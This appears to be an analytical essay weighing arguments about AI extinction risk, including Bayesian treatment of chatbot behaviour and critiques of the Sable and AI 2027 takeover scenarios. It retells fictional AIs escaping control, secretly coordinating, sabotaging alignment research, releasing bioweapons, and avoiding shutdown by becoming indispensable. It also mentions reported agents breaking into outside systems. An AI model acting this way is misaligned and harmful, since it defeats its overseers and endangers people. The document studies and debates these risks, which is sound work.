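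The essay's complaint that the pessimists' theory is unfalsifiable also conflicts with another of its complaints. Barnett and colleagues say the theory most naturally predicts that people would catch today's AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that this rarely if ever happens. If the theory does predict this, it is falsifiable, and the evidence so far counts against it. Pessimists would deny that the theory predicts this, because a system too weak to win has no reason to start a fight. That answer is sensible, but it means they can't count the good behaviour of weak systems as evidence for their theory.

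### Are the optimists any better tested?

Some pessimists reply that whether a theory can be falsified depends on which rival theory it is compared with. Suppose a dog is in a burning room, and someone predicts that the fire will grow and kill it. If another person expects the fire to go out, they will soon see who is right about the fire. But if the other person agrees that the fire will grow and thinks the dog will somehow survive, they can't test their disagreement until the end. Similarly, events have refuted the many people who doubted that AI would become as capable as it is now. But critics who expect the same next few years as the pessimists, with a happier ending, have passed no more tests than the pessimists have.

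An unfalsifiable claim can still be true. If nobody can test a claim, nobody can test its denial either, so the lack of a test can't be evidence against both. The planets were other worlds even before telescopes gave people a way to check.

But the reply doesn't explain where the pessimists' confidence comes from. If two theories predict the same observations, those observations give no reason to prefer either, so someone who began with a 50 per cent credence in each should still be at 50 per cent. Pessimists can say that they got to 95 per cent by reasoning, and mathematicians do learn new things without making new observations. But mathematicians do this by proving them, and the arguments about an AI's goals are not proofs.

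MIRI has also become more pessimistic over the years. If observations caused this, the opposite observations should have made its staff more hopeful. One defender of a similar view has said that part of the reason was seeing flaws in other researchers' alignment plans. The same defender has predicted that there will still be no clear theory of alignment. That is a real prediction, but many critics would also make it, because they don't think developers need such a theory.

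Building a superintelligence is the only full test of either side. If people built one with today's methods and survived, everyone could see that the strongest version of the pessimistic argument was wrong. The outcome that would refute the optimists would leave nobody alive to observe it. A critic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent therefore has no stronger case for demanding early predictions than a pessimist who puts it at 95 per cent has for refusing to make them. Barnett's challenge has much less force against someone who puts the risk at 15 per cent, because that person isn't claiming to know how things will end.

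### Is friendly behaviour evidence of friendly motives?

Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots that are nearly always polite and helpful. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is weak evidence about the systems' goals. They argue in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers trained the models until they seemed friendly, and that many different goals could lead a model to act that way.

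Barnett and colleagues object that one could make the same argument about anyone. Someone who brings homemade cookies to the office may be generous or may be planning to poison everyone. Many goals could lead a person to share food, and most of them may not be generous. Yet no sensible person would believe there was a poisoning plot without specific evidence of one.

Under Bayes' rule, evidence favours a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a colleague is kind, and that 20 per cent of kind colleagues and 5 per cent of unkind ones would bring cookies. If the colleague brings cookies, the person's probability that the colleague is kind should rise to 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05), or 80 per cent.

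The table applies the same rule to a chatbot. "Other motives" means motives that only happen to coincide with friendliness in ordinary use. The figures are illustrative, and each row starts from 50 per cent.

| Observation | Chance if motives are friendly | Chance with other motives | Credence in friendly motives afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague brings cookies | 20% | 5% | 80% |
| A chatbot trained to seem friendly does so | 99% | 90% | 52% |
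| The same chatbot is hostile | 1% | 10% | 9% |

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that training has made friendly behaviour likely whatever the chatbot's motives. Its friendliness is therefore only weak evidence, and raises the credence by two points.

Critics sometimes accuse pessimists of learning from every failure of alignment and never from a success. The table shows why it can be reasonable to learn more from a failure, which here lowers the credence by 41 points. But friendly behaviour is far more common, and the small increases it produces should balance the occasional large drop. Someone who becomes more worried when a chatbot is hostile must become at least slightly less worried each time it isn't.

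A model that has learned to seem friendly will probably do so in every conversation, so those small increases don't accumulate as they would from independent tests. Fifty independent tests would raise the credence in friendly motives from 50 to 99 per cent. But if nine in ten models with other motives would behave well in every ordinary conversation, fifty friendly conversations are no better evidence than one.

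Behaviour in new situations is more informative. Barnett and colleagues point out that people use AIs in many circumstances that never came up in training and keep giving them new tools. Suppose a friendly model would always behave well in new situations, and a model with other motives would do so half the time. Good behaviour in ten independent situations would then raise the probability that a model is friendly from 50 to 99.9 per cent. The probability would rise to only 91 per cent if there were a 10 per cent chance that a model with other motives would recognise all ten as tests and behave well for that reason.

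This is why Yudkowsky and Soares look at strange and stressful cases, where they expect the two kinds of model to behave differently. One example is jailbreaking, in which users write instructions that get a model to ignore its developer's rules. Skilled users often manage this within hours of a model's release. Barnett and colleagues answer that there is no reason to expect that someone will pick a superintelligence's inputs to make it misbehave. They have a point, though people would surely try to jailbreak a superintelligence if they could talk to it. Jailbreaks show that training hasn't produced good behaviour under all conditions, but not what a model would do when nobody is trying to make it misbehave.

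The cookie example is also less reassuring than it looks. Suppose one colleague in a million is a poisoner, that a poisoner would always bring cookies, and that 20 per cent of other colleagues would too. When a colleague brings cookies, the chance that this colleague is a poisoner rises fivefold, to about one in 200,000. People still eat the cookies because they know from experience that hardly any colleagues are murderers. Nobody has experience of superintelligences, so nobody can assume a similarly low chance that their motives are bad. But assuming that their motives are almost certainly bad would also need justification.

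Yudkowsky and Soares add that lessons from today's models may not carry over to a superintelligence, because AIs may redesign themselves or a new kind of algorithm may replace language models. If friendliness in current models reveals little about a superintelligence for this reason, the six kinds of misbehaviour that they list as evidence of alien drives reveal equally little.

### What could count as evidence before a catastrophe?

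A prediction deserves most credit when someone makes it before the result is known and their opponents expect something else. Some admirers credit MIRI with predicting that AI systems would exploit flaws in their rewards. A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues replies that researchers had seen this long before. In 1998, two researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a target but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it circled near its starting point. In 2004, others rewarded a Lego robot for staying on a track, and it drove back and forth along a straight stretch. This behaviour supports the claim that training can produce unintended goals, but pessimists were repeating what specialists already knew, and their critics don't deny it.

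The success of helpful chatbots favours the critics, since models turned out to understand what people mean and usually try to do it. Barnett and colleagues say Yudkowsky and Soares failed to predict this, but they cite no forecast in which optimists did. By 2013, the pessimist Rob Bensinger was arguing that a superintelligence would understand what people wanted and not care. Current models support his claim about understanding, though many critics of AI pessimism would also have predicted that a superintelligence would understand people. Current models can't yet show whether it would care.

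Several future observations could also shift the balance.

| Observation | Whom it would favour | Did either side commit to it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside any test, a model makes a serious attempt to seize power | Pessimists | Not clearly. Barnett and colleagues count the absence of plots in their own favour, but don't say how many attempts would change their minds. |
| Models misbehave less as they become more capable, even in tests they can't recognise | Critics | Partly. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to keep making AI safer by fixing problems, but give no rate or date. |
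| Researchers can reliably read a model's aims and find no hidden ones | Critics | No clear commitment. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such methods would carry over to a superintelligence. |
| AI slightly better than people at research improves itself only slowly | Critics who expect gradual progress | One person who took the idea of a sudden leap seriously said this would be evidence against it, but Yudkowsky and Soares say their argument doesn't need a leap. |

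The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face isn't a clear case of the first observation, because the agents seem to have been trying to understand how a test was scored, not to gain power for its own sake. Both sides can explain the break-in fairly easily afterwards, which is a good reason to state probabilities beforehand.

For example, suppose pessimists put the chance of a serious attempt to seize power by 2030 at 60 per cent, and critics put it at 10. A reader who trusted them equally should raise their confidence in the pessimists' view from 50 to 86 per cent if an attempt occurred, and lower it to 31 per cent if it didn't. If both sides refused to give numbers, each could say afterwards that it had expected the result.

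Betting is another way to make people commit to their predictions, but a pessimist can't collect on a bet that everyone will die. Two readers of Barnett and colleagues tried to solve this problem with a bet in which the sceptic would pay the more worried reader $1,000 at once and, if the sceptic won, receive $2,000 at the end of 2034, adjusted for the growth of world stock markets. The sceptic thought the chance of human extinction this century was much lower than 1 per cent, and guessed that there was about a 25 per cent chance of not being repaid for reasons unrelated to AI. The worried reader was interested but put off deciding.

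The worried reader expected money to lose its value whether AI killed everyone or made everyone immensely rich. Accepting the bet would therefore have shown how soon the reader expected AI to transform the world, but very little about whether the reader expected people to survive it.

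## What are the catastrophe scenarios for, and does the argument depend on them?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that people can predict the outcome without knowing how it will come about, yet they devote one of their book's three parts to a single scenario. Five other writers had published a different scenario, *AI 2027*, five months earlier. These are the best-known accounts of how AI might kill everyone, and much of the criticism of pessimists is really criticism of one or the other.

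### The story of Sable

In the near future, a company called Galvanic finishes training an AI called Sable, which reasons mostly in its own notation, which people can't read. It also has a long-term memory like a person's and performs better the more machines it runs on in parallel, as AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes. Galvanic sets it to work for a night on famous unsolved math problems. During the night, Sable realizes that it could get more of what it wants if it were free of Galvanic, and finds a way to pass its plan on to later copies of itself.

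Galvanic then sells Sable's services to other businesses. The copies secretly cooperate, get Sable onto computers that Galvanic doesn't control, earn money and recruit human helpers. Sable designs and releases a virus that gives people cancer. The survivors need AI to find treatments and to do the work of the dead, so they build more of the chips and robots that Sable wants. Once Sable can do without people, it makes itself far more intelligent and uses up the Earth for its own purposes, which kills everyone.

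Yudkowsky and Soares offer the Sable story as an illustration and say that it "isn't a prediction". In *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they explain that they had no room for ten stories and set this one in the near future because that is easier to write about. They are unsure whether anything like it will happen soon. They also made Galvanic fairly careful, to give Sable a challenge.

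Yudkowsky and Soares chose the story's pace partly with readers in mind. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could then have jumped to the end. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls this version entirely plausible, but Yudkowsky and Soares thought readers would find it less plausible. That is sensible storytelling, but it means that a reader who finds the story believable does so partly because they wrote it to seem believable.

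*Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* makes a stronger claim for the last chapter, describing it as a best guess about what physics allows. It admits that the particular technologies, such as artificial ribosomes, are speculative, but says it is easier to predict that a superintelligence would get close to the physical limits.

### AI 2027 and its two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 onwards. OpenBrain concentrates on AIs that can speed up AI research. By early 2026, it is using its model Agent-1 to improve its algorithms 50 per cent faster than it could without AI. In 2027, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model. AI takes over the company's coding and then its research, and each generation helps build a better one until superintelligence arrives in December.

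Before then, people at OpenBrain notice signs that a system called Agent-4 is sabotaging alignment research. The company wants to carry on anyway, so someone quits and leaks the evidence to the New York Times. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down, knowing that China is only a few months behind.

In the "race" ending they carry on. Agent-4 builds a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, and the company and the government let the AIs make more and more of their decisions because the AIs are much better at making them. The American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, arrange what looks like a peace deal and hand over control to a joint system, Consensus-1. Robots build factories that build more robots. In 2030, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

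In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and switches to a safer way of building AI, which works. China's AI is still misaligned, and this ending also includes a deal, but humanity survives, perhaps with very few people holding a lot of power.

In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Eli Lifland, one of the authors, explained what they were claiming. On the big questions, such as timing, misalignment and the role of governments, they generally wrote what they thought most likely. They then added details they knew were individually unlikely. For example, Lifland recalled giving a 10 or 20 per cent chance to Agent-4 coming to value power and resources for their own sake. They considered the race ending more likely than the slowdown, and wrote the second ending partly because a single one might have made them look more certain than they were.

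*AI 2027* therefore forecasts the broad course of events and uses the details as illustration. It doesn't describe the single most likely path, and Lifland gave a good reason for not writing that one. Suppose there is a 3 per cent chance each month of something very strange happening. An author who always picks the most likely event will write two years in which nothing strange happens, although the chance of at least one such event in that time is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or 52 per cent.

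The year in the title of AI 2027 has also misled people. It was roughly the mode of the team's forecast, meaning the year in which they thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was most likely to arrive. They define AGI as AI better than the best human experts at practically all mental tasks. The median is the year by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. If someone gives 2027 a 15 per cent chance, gives each of the next three years 12 per cent and spreads the rest over later decades, the mode is 2027 but the median is 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author and a former OpenAI researcher, had a median of 2028 at publication.

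### What can a scenario establish?

A scenario can show that something is possible. If someone claims that AI could never kill everyone, one workable route refutes the claim, however unlikely it is. In 2016 Eric Schmidt asked whether people wouldn't notice and turn off the computers, and *AI 2027* gives a fairly good answer. In its story, the people who could order a shutdown depend on the AI's advice and fear the rival country's AI more than their own. But a route has to work at every step, so Sable's virus shows nothing if no virus could do what Sable's does. Even a route that works at every step doesn't show how probable the outcome is.

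Writing a scenario can also expose assumptions that go unnoticed in a general argument. Many people had imagined that a misaligned AI would try to escape from its developer. Kokotajlo persuaded his co-authors that it would usually do better to stay, because the leading companies own most of the chips, and an AI that escaped might be caught or fall behind more capable AIs. If it stays, it can end up advising the company and then the government.

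This reasoning depends on one company being well ahead. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland, pointed out that if three companies were level, an AI that took over one of them might influence only a third of the government. Lifland suspected that one company would still end up ahead, but he wasn't sure of that, or of whether three misaligned AIs would cooperate. The assumption critics should attack is therefore easier to find in the story than in a general statement about instrumental convergence.

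The authors also tried for a while to write a hopeful ending in which people slowed down for long enough to solve alignment even if it proved very difficult, but they couldn't make the international politics believable. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* calls the race ending the only realistic one and says the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". The failure to write a safer ending is some evidence that a long slowdown would be hard to arrange, though strictly it shows only that a few people couldn't think of a way. Thomas Larsen, another of the authors, has since argued for a long slowdown. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal for a "verified slowdown" between the US and China that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

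People can check a scenario as a forecast when it includes dates and numbers. *AI 2027* has many of both and Sable's story has hardly any, so only *AI 2027* can gain or lose credibility as events unfold. However, a correct prediction supports only the part of the story that has come true and whatever general view of AI the prediction was based on.

Finally, stories persuade people. Lifland said that a scenario feels more real than an abstract argument and that people are more likely to finish reading it. Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, which Lifland thinks probably contributed a lot to the scenario's success. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. Those visits reflect the quality of Alexander's writing and are not evidence about superintelligence. Psychological experiments would be needed to find out whether such stories make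 people overestimate the danger.

### Do the stories replace evidence?

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, complain that nearly every chapter of the 2025 book opens with an allegory or is fiction. In the chapter that makes the main case for misalignment, they count a roughly 800-word dialogue between two aliens watching the Earth and more than 1,400 words about Galvanic training another imaginary AI, Mink. They think such ideas might make interesting fiction but are a poor guide to policy.

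This is a fair criticism of the book. A parable can explain what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by an AI having unintended goals, but it can't show that real training produces them. Collier, who takes the risk far more seriously than Barnett and colleagues do, also found the book full of examples that don't quite make sense. The complaint applies less to the Sable chapters, because Yudkowsky and Soares don't present them as evidence. They warn against getting too fixated on one narrative and say that an endpoint is predictable only when almost all paths lead to it. Neither one story nor a hundred could show that almost all paths lead to catastrophe, because Yudkowsky and Soares would have chosen which stories to tell.

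Pinker criticizes the ending of *AI 2027*. His November essay opens, under the heading "Really? Really?", with the passage in which the AI Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons and sends drones to kill the survivors. He stresses that in the scenario, the AI attacks the people it has enriched just after the Dow Jones index passes one million, about 20 times its present value. He also notes that 2027, the authors' most likely year, was then only about six weeks away, but acknowledges that their medians were later.

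The order of events is less arbitrary than Pinker makes it sound. In the story, the AI needs people until its robots can run an economy without them, and it keeps people cooperative by making them rich. But when Filan asked why a superintelligence would wait more than two years, Lifland said the authors had no strong view about the timing and hadn't thought much about it.

Lifland shares some of Pinker's doubt about the killing. He puts the chance that a misaligned AI in control would kill all humans at less than 50 per cent, because keeping them alive would take very little of its resources. Even a very slight concern for people could be enough to make it move them out of the way instead. He thinks the point of no return comes in late 2027, more than two years before anyone dies in the story, so people would still lose control over their future if the biological weapons were taken out of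 the story.

This concession damages Yudkowsky and Soares's case more than it damages *AI 2027*. Someone who gives AI takeover a 40 per cent chance and agrees with Lifland about what would follow should put the chance of extinction from takeover below 20 per cent, but the chance of an existential catastrophe in the broader sense would still be 40 per cent.

### Is there a double standard?

Defenders of scenarios complain that when they leave out the details, critics ask how an AI could possibly kill everyone, and when they supply them, critics call the result science fiction. Lifland mentioned a version of this problem with *AI 2027*. He thinks it should perhaps have had more strange events, because the real future will probably have some, but each one would have given critics more "ammo".

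The complaint is justified when a critic asks for a possible route to catastrophe and then rejects it for being improbable. Every detailed story about the next ten years is improbable, including stories in which nothing much happens. If a critic says that an AI without hands can't hurt anyone, it is enough to reply that it could pay people to act for it, even if nobody can say whom it would pay.

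Pointing out that some story must come true doesn't answer a critic who wanted to know how *likely* catastrophe is. Nor can authors fairly call a scenario a forecast when events match it and an illustration when they don't. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly avoid this problem by saying from the start that their Sable story isn't a prediction. *AI 2027* claimed more for its scenario, and critics are entitled to hold it to that claim.

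Some details also deserve criticism because the rest of the plot depends on them. One way to identify these is to replace a detail and see whether the story still works. The virus in Sable's story can be replaced easily, since an AI with so many options could use another weapon. Alexander objected to the technical advance that makes Sable so capable overnight. AI in Context, a video channel, has more or less tested this detail by retelling the story without Sable's long-term memory or parallel scaling. Its makers think more capable versions of existing technology might be sufficient. The assumption that no other AI is as smart as Sable is harder to replace, because people with help from an equally capable system might notice what Sable was doing. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this assumption as partly realistic, but a critic who rejects it is disputing the argument as well as the plot.

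### The trouble with the timeline model

*AI 2027* came with five appendices of supporting research. One forecasts when AI will be able to do an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the computational physicist titotal (2025) examined both the description and the code of this forecast.

The simpler of its two methods starts from METR's measure of AI ability. An AI has an 80 per cent time horizon of one hour if it succeeds at 80 per cent of tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The model started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. It gave a probability of about 40 per cent to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. On that curve, even an infinite number of doublings takes only

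4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting length. The table shows how long an AI would take to reach a horizon of 250 hours (about a month and a half of work), the lower of two forecasters' thresholds. The table leaves out the model's further speed-up from AI helping with research.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
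|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 46 | 206 months | 45 months |

An AI limited to tasks lasting 15 billionths of a second would be 60 billion times further behind, yet on the accelerating curve it would arrive little more than a year later. The curve's forecast can therefore depend only slightly on present ability. titotal also fitted a different accelerating curve to the same data. It matched the past about equally well but predicted a horizon of a few months in 2030, when the first curve predicted an infinite one.

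The forecast had other faults. One of the authors' arguments for acceleration, that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, was actually evidence against it. A graph that Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared as the scenario's prediction didn't come from the model. In the second method, which the authors preferred, they fitted a curve to scores on a research benchmark, but the simulation used the forecasters' own estimates of the dates.

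In a reply under the essay, Lifland withdrew the faulty argument, agreed that the graph was unrepresentative, promised clearer explanations and awarded titotal $500 for finding the mistakes. He still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and called the model the "least bad" available. A revised version, which he had already prepared, gave a median arrival date for superhuman coders of 2029 or 2030, depending on the method, and about a 25 to 40 per cent chance that they would arrive by the end of 2027. Without any built-in acceleration, he said, the chance was lower but still above 10 per cent.

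Opinions differed on how much this mattered. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the substance of titotal's critique but said titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* reported that its author had already set the probability of the accelerating curve to about zero when trying out the code. One commenter on titotal's essay disputed that a poor model is better than none, citing the economist Paul Samuelson, who forecast that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one.

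titotal's criticism shows that the date came mainly from the authors' judgement, and that the simulations made it look better supported than it was. That doesn't make the date wrong. titotal drew six curves that arguably fit the data, and they put superhuman coding anywhere from less than a year away to never. None of this touches AI's goals or what a superintelligence could do, and the pessimistic argument needs no date. It does bear on whether people would have time to correct their mistakes, since the intelligence explosion in *AI 2027* leaves them only a few months.

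### How has AI 2027 fared?

In early 2026, the authors graded their forecasts for 2025. They judged that what they could measure had moved at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and that most of their less quantitative forecasts were on track. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives 32 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the pace it would take 49 months and arrive in spring 2029, although the scenario doesn't assume a steady pace and there is no reason to expect one.

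The financial forecasts were largely accurate. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected AI companies' revenues to triple during 2025 and annual spending on data centres to reach $400 billion. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion to more than $20 billion, and Mint's *Big Tech's spending spree is about far more than capex* (2026) reports that capital spending by the four biggest technology companies exceeded $400 billion. The coding forecast was too optimistic. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected AI agents to score 85 per cent on a standard programming benchmark in mid-2025, but the best models that August scored about 75 per cent.

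Kokotajlo and Lifland have also changed their timelines. In the AXRP interview, Lifland said that Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to 2030, with about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2027. Lifland's own medians were about 2035 for AGI and 2036 for superintelligence. He added that impressive new models might bring these dates forward again. The years they considered most likely had changed less than their medians. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published the new figures in a table that gave the mode for one milestone and the median for another, which led one reader to think it predicted AGI before superhuman coders.

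Kokotajlo has a good record of forecasting AI development. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a scenario for the years up to 2026. He got many things wrong, but he predicted American restrictions on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. His expectations about the next few years therefore deserve more weight than most people's.

But the accuracy of *AI 2027* so far doesn't make its catastrophic ending any more likely than the one in which people survive. The two endings share the same story until the committee's vote in late 2027, so everything *AI 2027* got right about 2025 and 2026 fits both equally well.

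The events of 2026 are slightly more informative about the vote. When OpenAI and Anthropic found that their agents had attacked outside organisations, both paused some of their work, whereas OpenBrain at first wants to carry on despite signs of sabotage. This is mild evidence for the hopeful branch, but the real pauses were mostly short, and the companies weren't facing a Chinese rival with a stolen copy of their best model. The real agents also broke into other people's computers, while Agent-4 stays where it is and tries to look trustworthy. The discovery of these clumsier agents doesn't show that anyone would find a system like Agent-4 if one existed in 2026.

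### What is left without the stories?

If nobody had written either scenario, the claim that people can build superintelligence would be just as well supported, because the evidence for it is the progress of real systems. The claims that developers can't choose an AI's goals and that those goals will conflict with human survival would also be as strong or as weak as they are now, because both scenarios assume what the AI wants. Yudkowsky and Soares give Sable odd preferences to show what they mean by unintended ones, and *AI 2027* lists several possible goals for Agent-4 and picks one.

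Without the scenarios, the claim that a superintelligence would win would lose the most support. Pessimists would be left with the comparison with Stockfish and some general remarks about hacking, money and persuasion, and a reader could reasonably ask how an AI in a data centre would use any of this to kill everybody. The scenarios connect these points in a sequence of events. They don't show that the plan would succeed against people who resist competently, since the writers choose how competent those people are. Yudkowsky and Soares at least had this problem in mind when they made Galvanic, the AI company in their story, careful.

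Without *AI 2027*, the claim that warning signs will come too late, or that people will learn too little from them, loses its clearest illustration. In that scenario, people see and understand the warnings but carry on because a competitor is close behind. This is more believable than a story in which nobody notices anything, and it suggests practical measures, such as protecting model weights from theft so that a company can slow down without losing its lead. But the general argument about racing already implies such pressure, and a fictional committee's vote isn't evidence of how a real committee would vote.

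Most of the reasons for believing that catastrophe is possible don't depend on either scenario. To be nearly certain of catastrophe, a person would need to know that hardly any paths avoid it, and the scenarios don't support that claim. *AI 2027* even includes a path on which people survive, based on roughly the same premises as its other path.

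## Do vivid scenarios distort judgement?

Psychologists have studied how stories affect judgements of probability since the 1970s, mostly by asking people about elections, illnesses and cars that won't start. Their experiments give some support to critics who distrust vivid accounts of an AI takeover, but also support the pessimists by showing that people underrate dangers nobody has described to them.

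### A story can't be likelier than its ending

Every future in which Sable releases a virus and humanity dies is also a future in which humanity dies. The story therefore can't be more probable than the bare outcome, and it is less probable if humanity could die in any other way. For any two events,

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Someone who judges A and B together to be more probable than B alone commits the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed how common this is by describing a woman named Linda to 142 students. Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be right, but 85 per cent chose it.

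Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge a description's likelihood by how well it fits what they know, and neglect how many possibilities it covers. Expertise did little to prevent this error. When they asked doctors to rank a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood, on average 91 per cent ranked an unusual symptom combined with a typical one above the unusual symptom alone.

Adding a motive can have the same effect. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, police are investigating a businessman who was once convicted of smuggling. When the list of possible findings included "killed one of his employees", 23 per cent of students thought this more likely than his being a drug addict. When that finding also included a motive, to stop the employee talking to the police, 50 per cent did, although he could have killed an employee for many other reasons.

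In the experiment closest to the dispute about AI, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A separate group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The geometric mean, an average that limits the effect of a few large answers, was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together.

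The second group therefore rated the combination more than three times as likely as the first group rated one of its parts. If the combination has a 0.47 per cent chance, a break in relations must have at least that chance, and it has exactly that chance only if every break follows an invasion. If half of them do, the chance of a break must be 0.94 per cent, almost seven times the first group's estimate.

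The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was wrong. A good story may have led the analysts who read about Poland to overestimate the risk, or the others may have overlooked a serious danger. Poland was under martial law at the time, and Soviet troops had invaded Czechoslovakia 14 years earlier, so an invasion was plausible. Similarly, someone who becomes more worried after reading *AI 2027* may have been misled by its details or may have learned something.

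The effect was smaller when analysts estimated the chance of a 30 per cent drop in American oil consumption. Their average estimate was 0.22 per cent for the drop alone and 0.36 per cent for the drop together with a dramatic rise in prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that anyone asked about falling consumption would think of rising prices unprompted. If so, a scenario has most influence when it supplies a cause that readers wouldn't have thought of. *AI 2027* does this when its misaligned AI stays with its developer and gains influence as an adviser. Such a cause is also the most useful thing a scenario can offer, so a large effect on readers doesn't by itself mean they have made a mistake.

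### When people avoid the fallacy

Small changes to a question can prevent many of these errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to estimate how many men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and how many were both over 55 and had had one. The table shows how often students gave a higher estimate for the second group than for the first, for each version of the question.

| What students estimated | Share who made the error |
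|---|---|
| Percentages of men | 65% |
| Percentages, including the percentage over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, including the number over 55 | 11% |

Thinking about 100 individual men probably makes it easier to see that the men who are over 55 and have had heart attacks are only some of the men who have had heart attacks. Statistical training also helped when the comparison was obvious. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 per cent made the error in a simple version of the Linda problem. But when the two statements appeared in a longer list, 85 per cent of doctoral students in decision science made it.

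Some psychologists object that participants may misunderstand the question, for instance by taking "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone who is either. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, tested this with 1,032 people recruited online. Each person saw only one description and estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted it. The average was 9.9 for "bank tellers" and 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists". The clearer wording "bank tellers and are feminists" gave 19.6, so misunderstanding "and" doesn't explain the result.

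They also described James, a college dropout from a family of artists. Participants estimated that 18.4 in 100 people like him were Republicans and that 15.2 were both Republicans and artists, which is consistent because the second group can't be larger than the first. So the fallacy is real, but it doesn't appear with every description, and asking for numbers of people doesn't always prevent it. Chandrashekar and colleagues didn't repeat the forecasters' task, so the result from Istanbul has less support than the one about Linda. Tversky and Kahneman warned that they had designed their problems to produce errors, so their percentages don't measure how often people make such errors in ordinary life.

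### Does picturing an outcome make it seem likelier?

A reader can avoid the conjunction fallacy and still overestimate the chance of catastrophe after reading a scenario. Someone who raises their estimate of catastrophe from 5 to 20 per cent after reading the Sable story, while giving the story itself a 1 per cent chance, has broken no rule of probability. The worry is that simply imagining the story made catastrophe seem more likely to them.

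Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining an event makes people think it more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, he asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than students who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but it didn't change their predictions of how many games the team would win.

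Earlier researchers had found that explaining a hypothetical event made it seem more likely, and they thought people were persuaded by the causes they came up with. Carroll asked some of his students to explain the event as well as imagine it, but the explaining made no difference. He concluded that people judge an event more likely when it comes to mind easily, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic.

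Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In a 1985 study, Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about a disease supposedly spreading on campus and asked some of them to imagine catching it. Imagining the disease made students think they were more likely to catch it if the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely if the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver.

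Sherman's result matters for AI because sceptics often ask how a superintelligence could kill everyone, try to picture it, fail, and become more confident that it couldn't happen. Difficulty picturing something is weak evidence against it, especially when it would involve technology that doesn't exist yet. The ease of picturing Sable's virus is equally weak evidence that an AI could make such a virus.

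Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a more general account in 1994, called support theory. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, *s*, meaning roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

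P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

People usually judge a hypothesis more likely when its parts are spelled out, because this reminds them of possibilities they had neglected. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students put the chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause at 58 per cent on average. Other students gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and those figures added up to 73 per cent.

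About 92 per cent of deaths actually had natural causes, so the longer list of natural causes brought the students' estimates closer to the truth. But listing the unnatural causes separately raised the students' estimate for them from 32 to 53 per cent, when the true figure was about 8. People who hear a danger described in more detail therefore tend to think it more likely, whether or not they had underrated it before.

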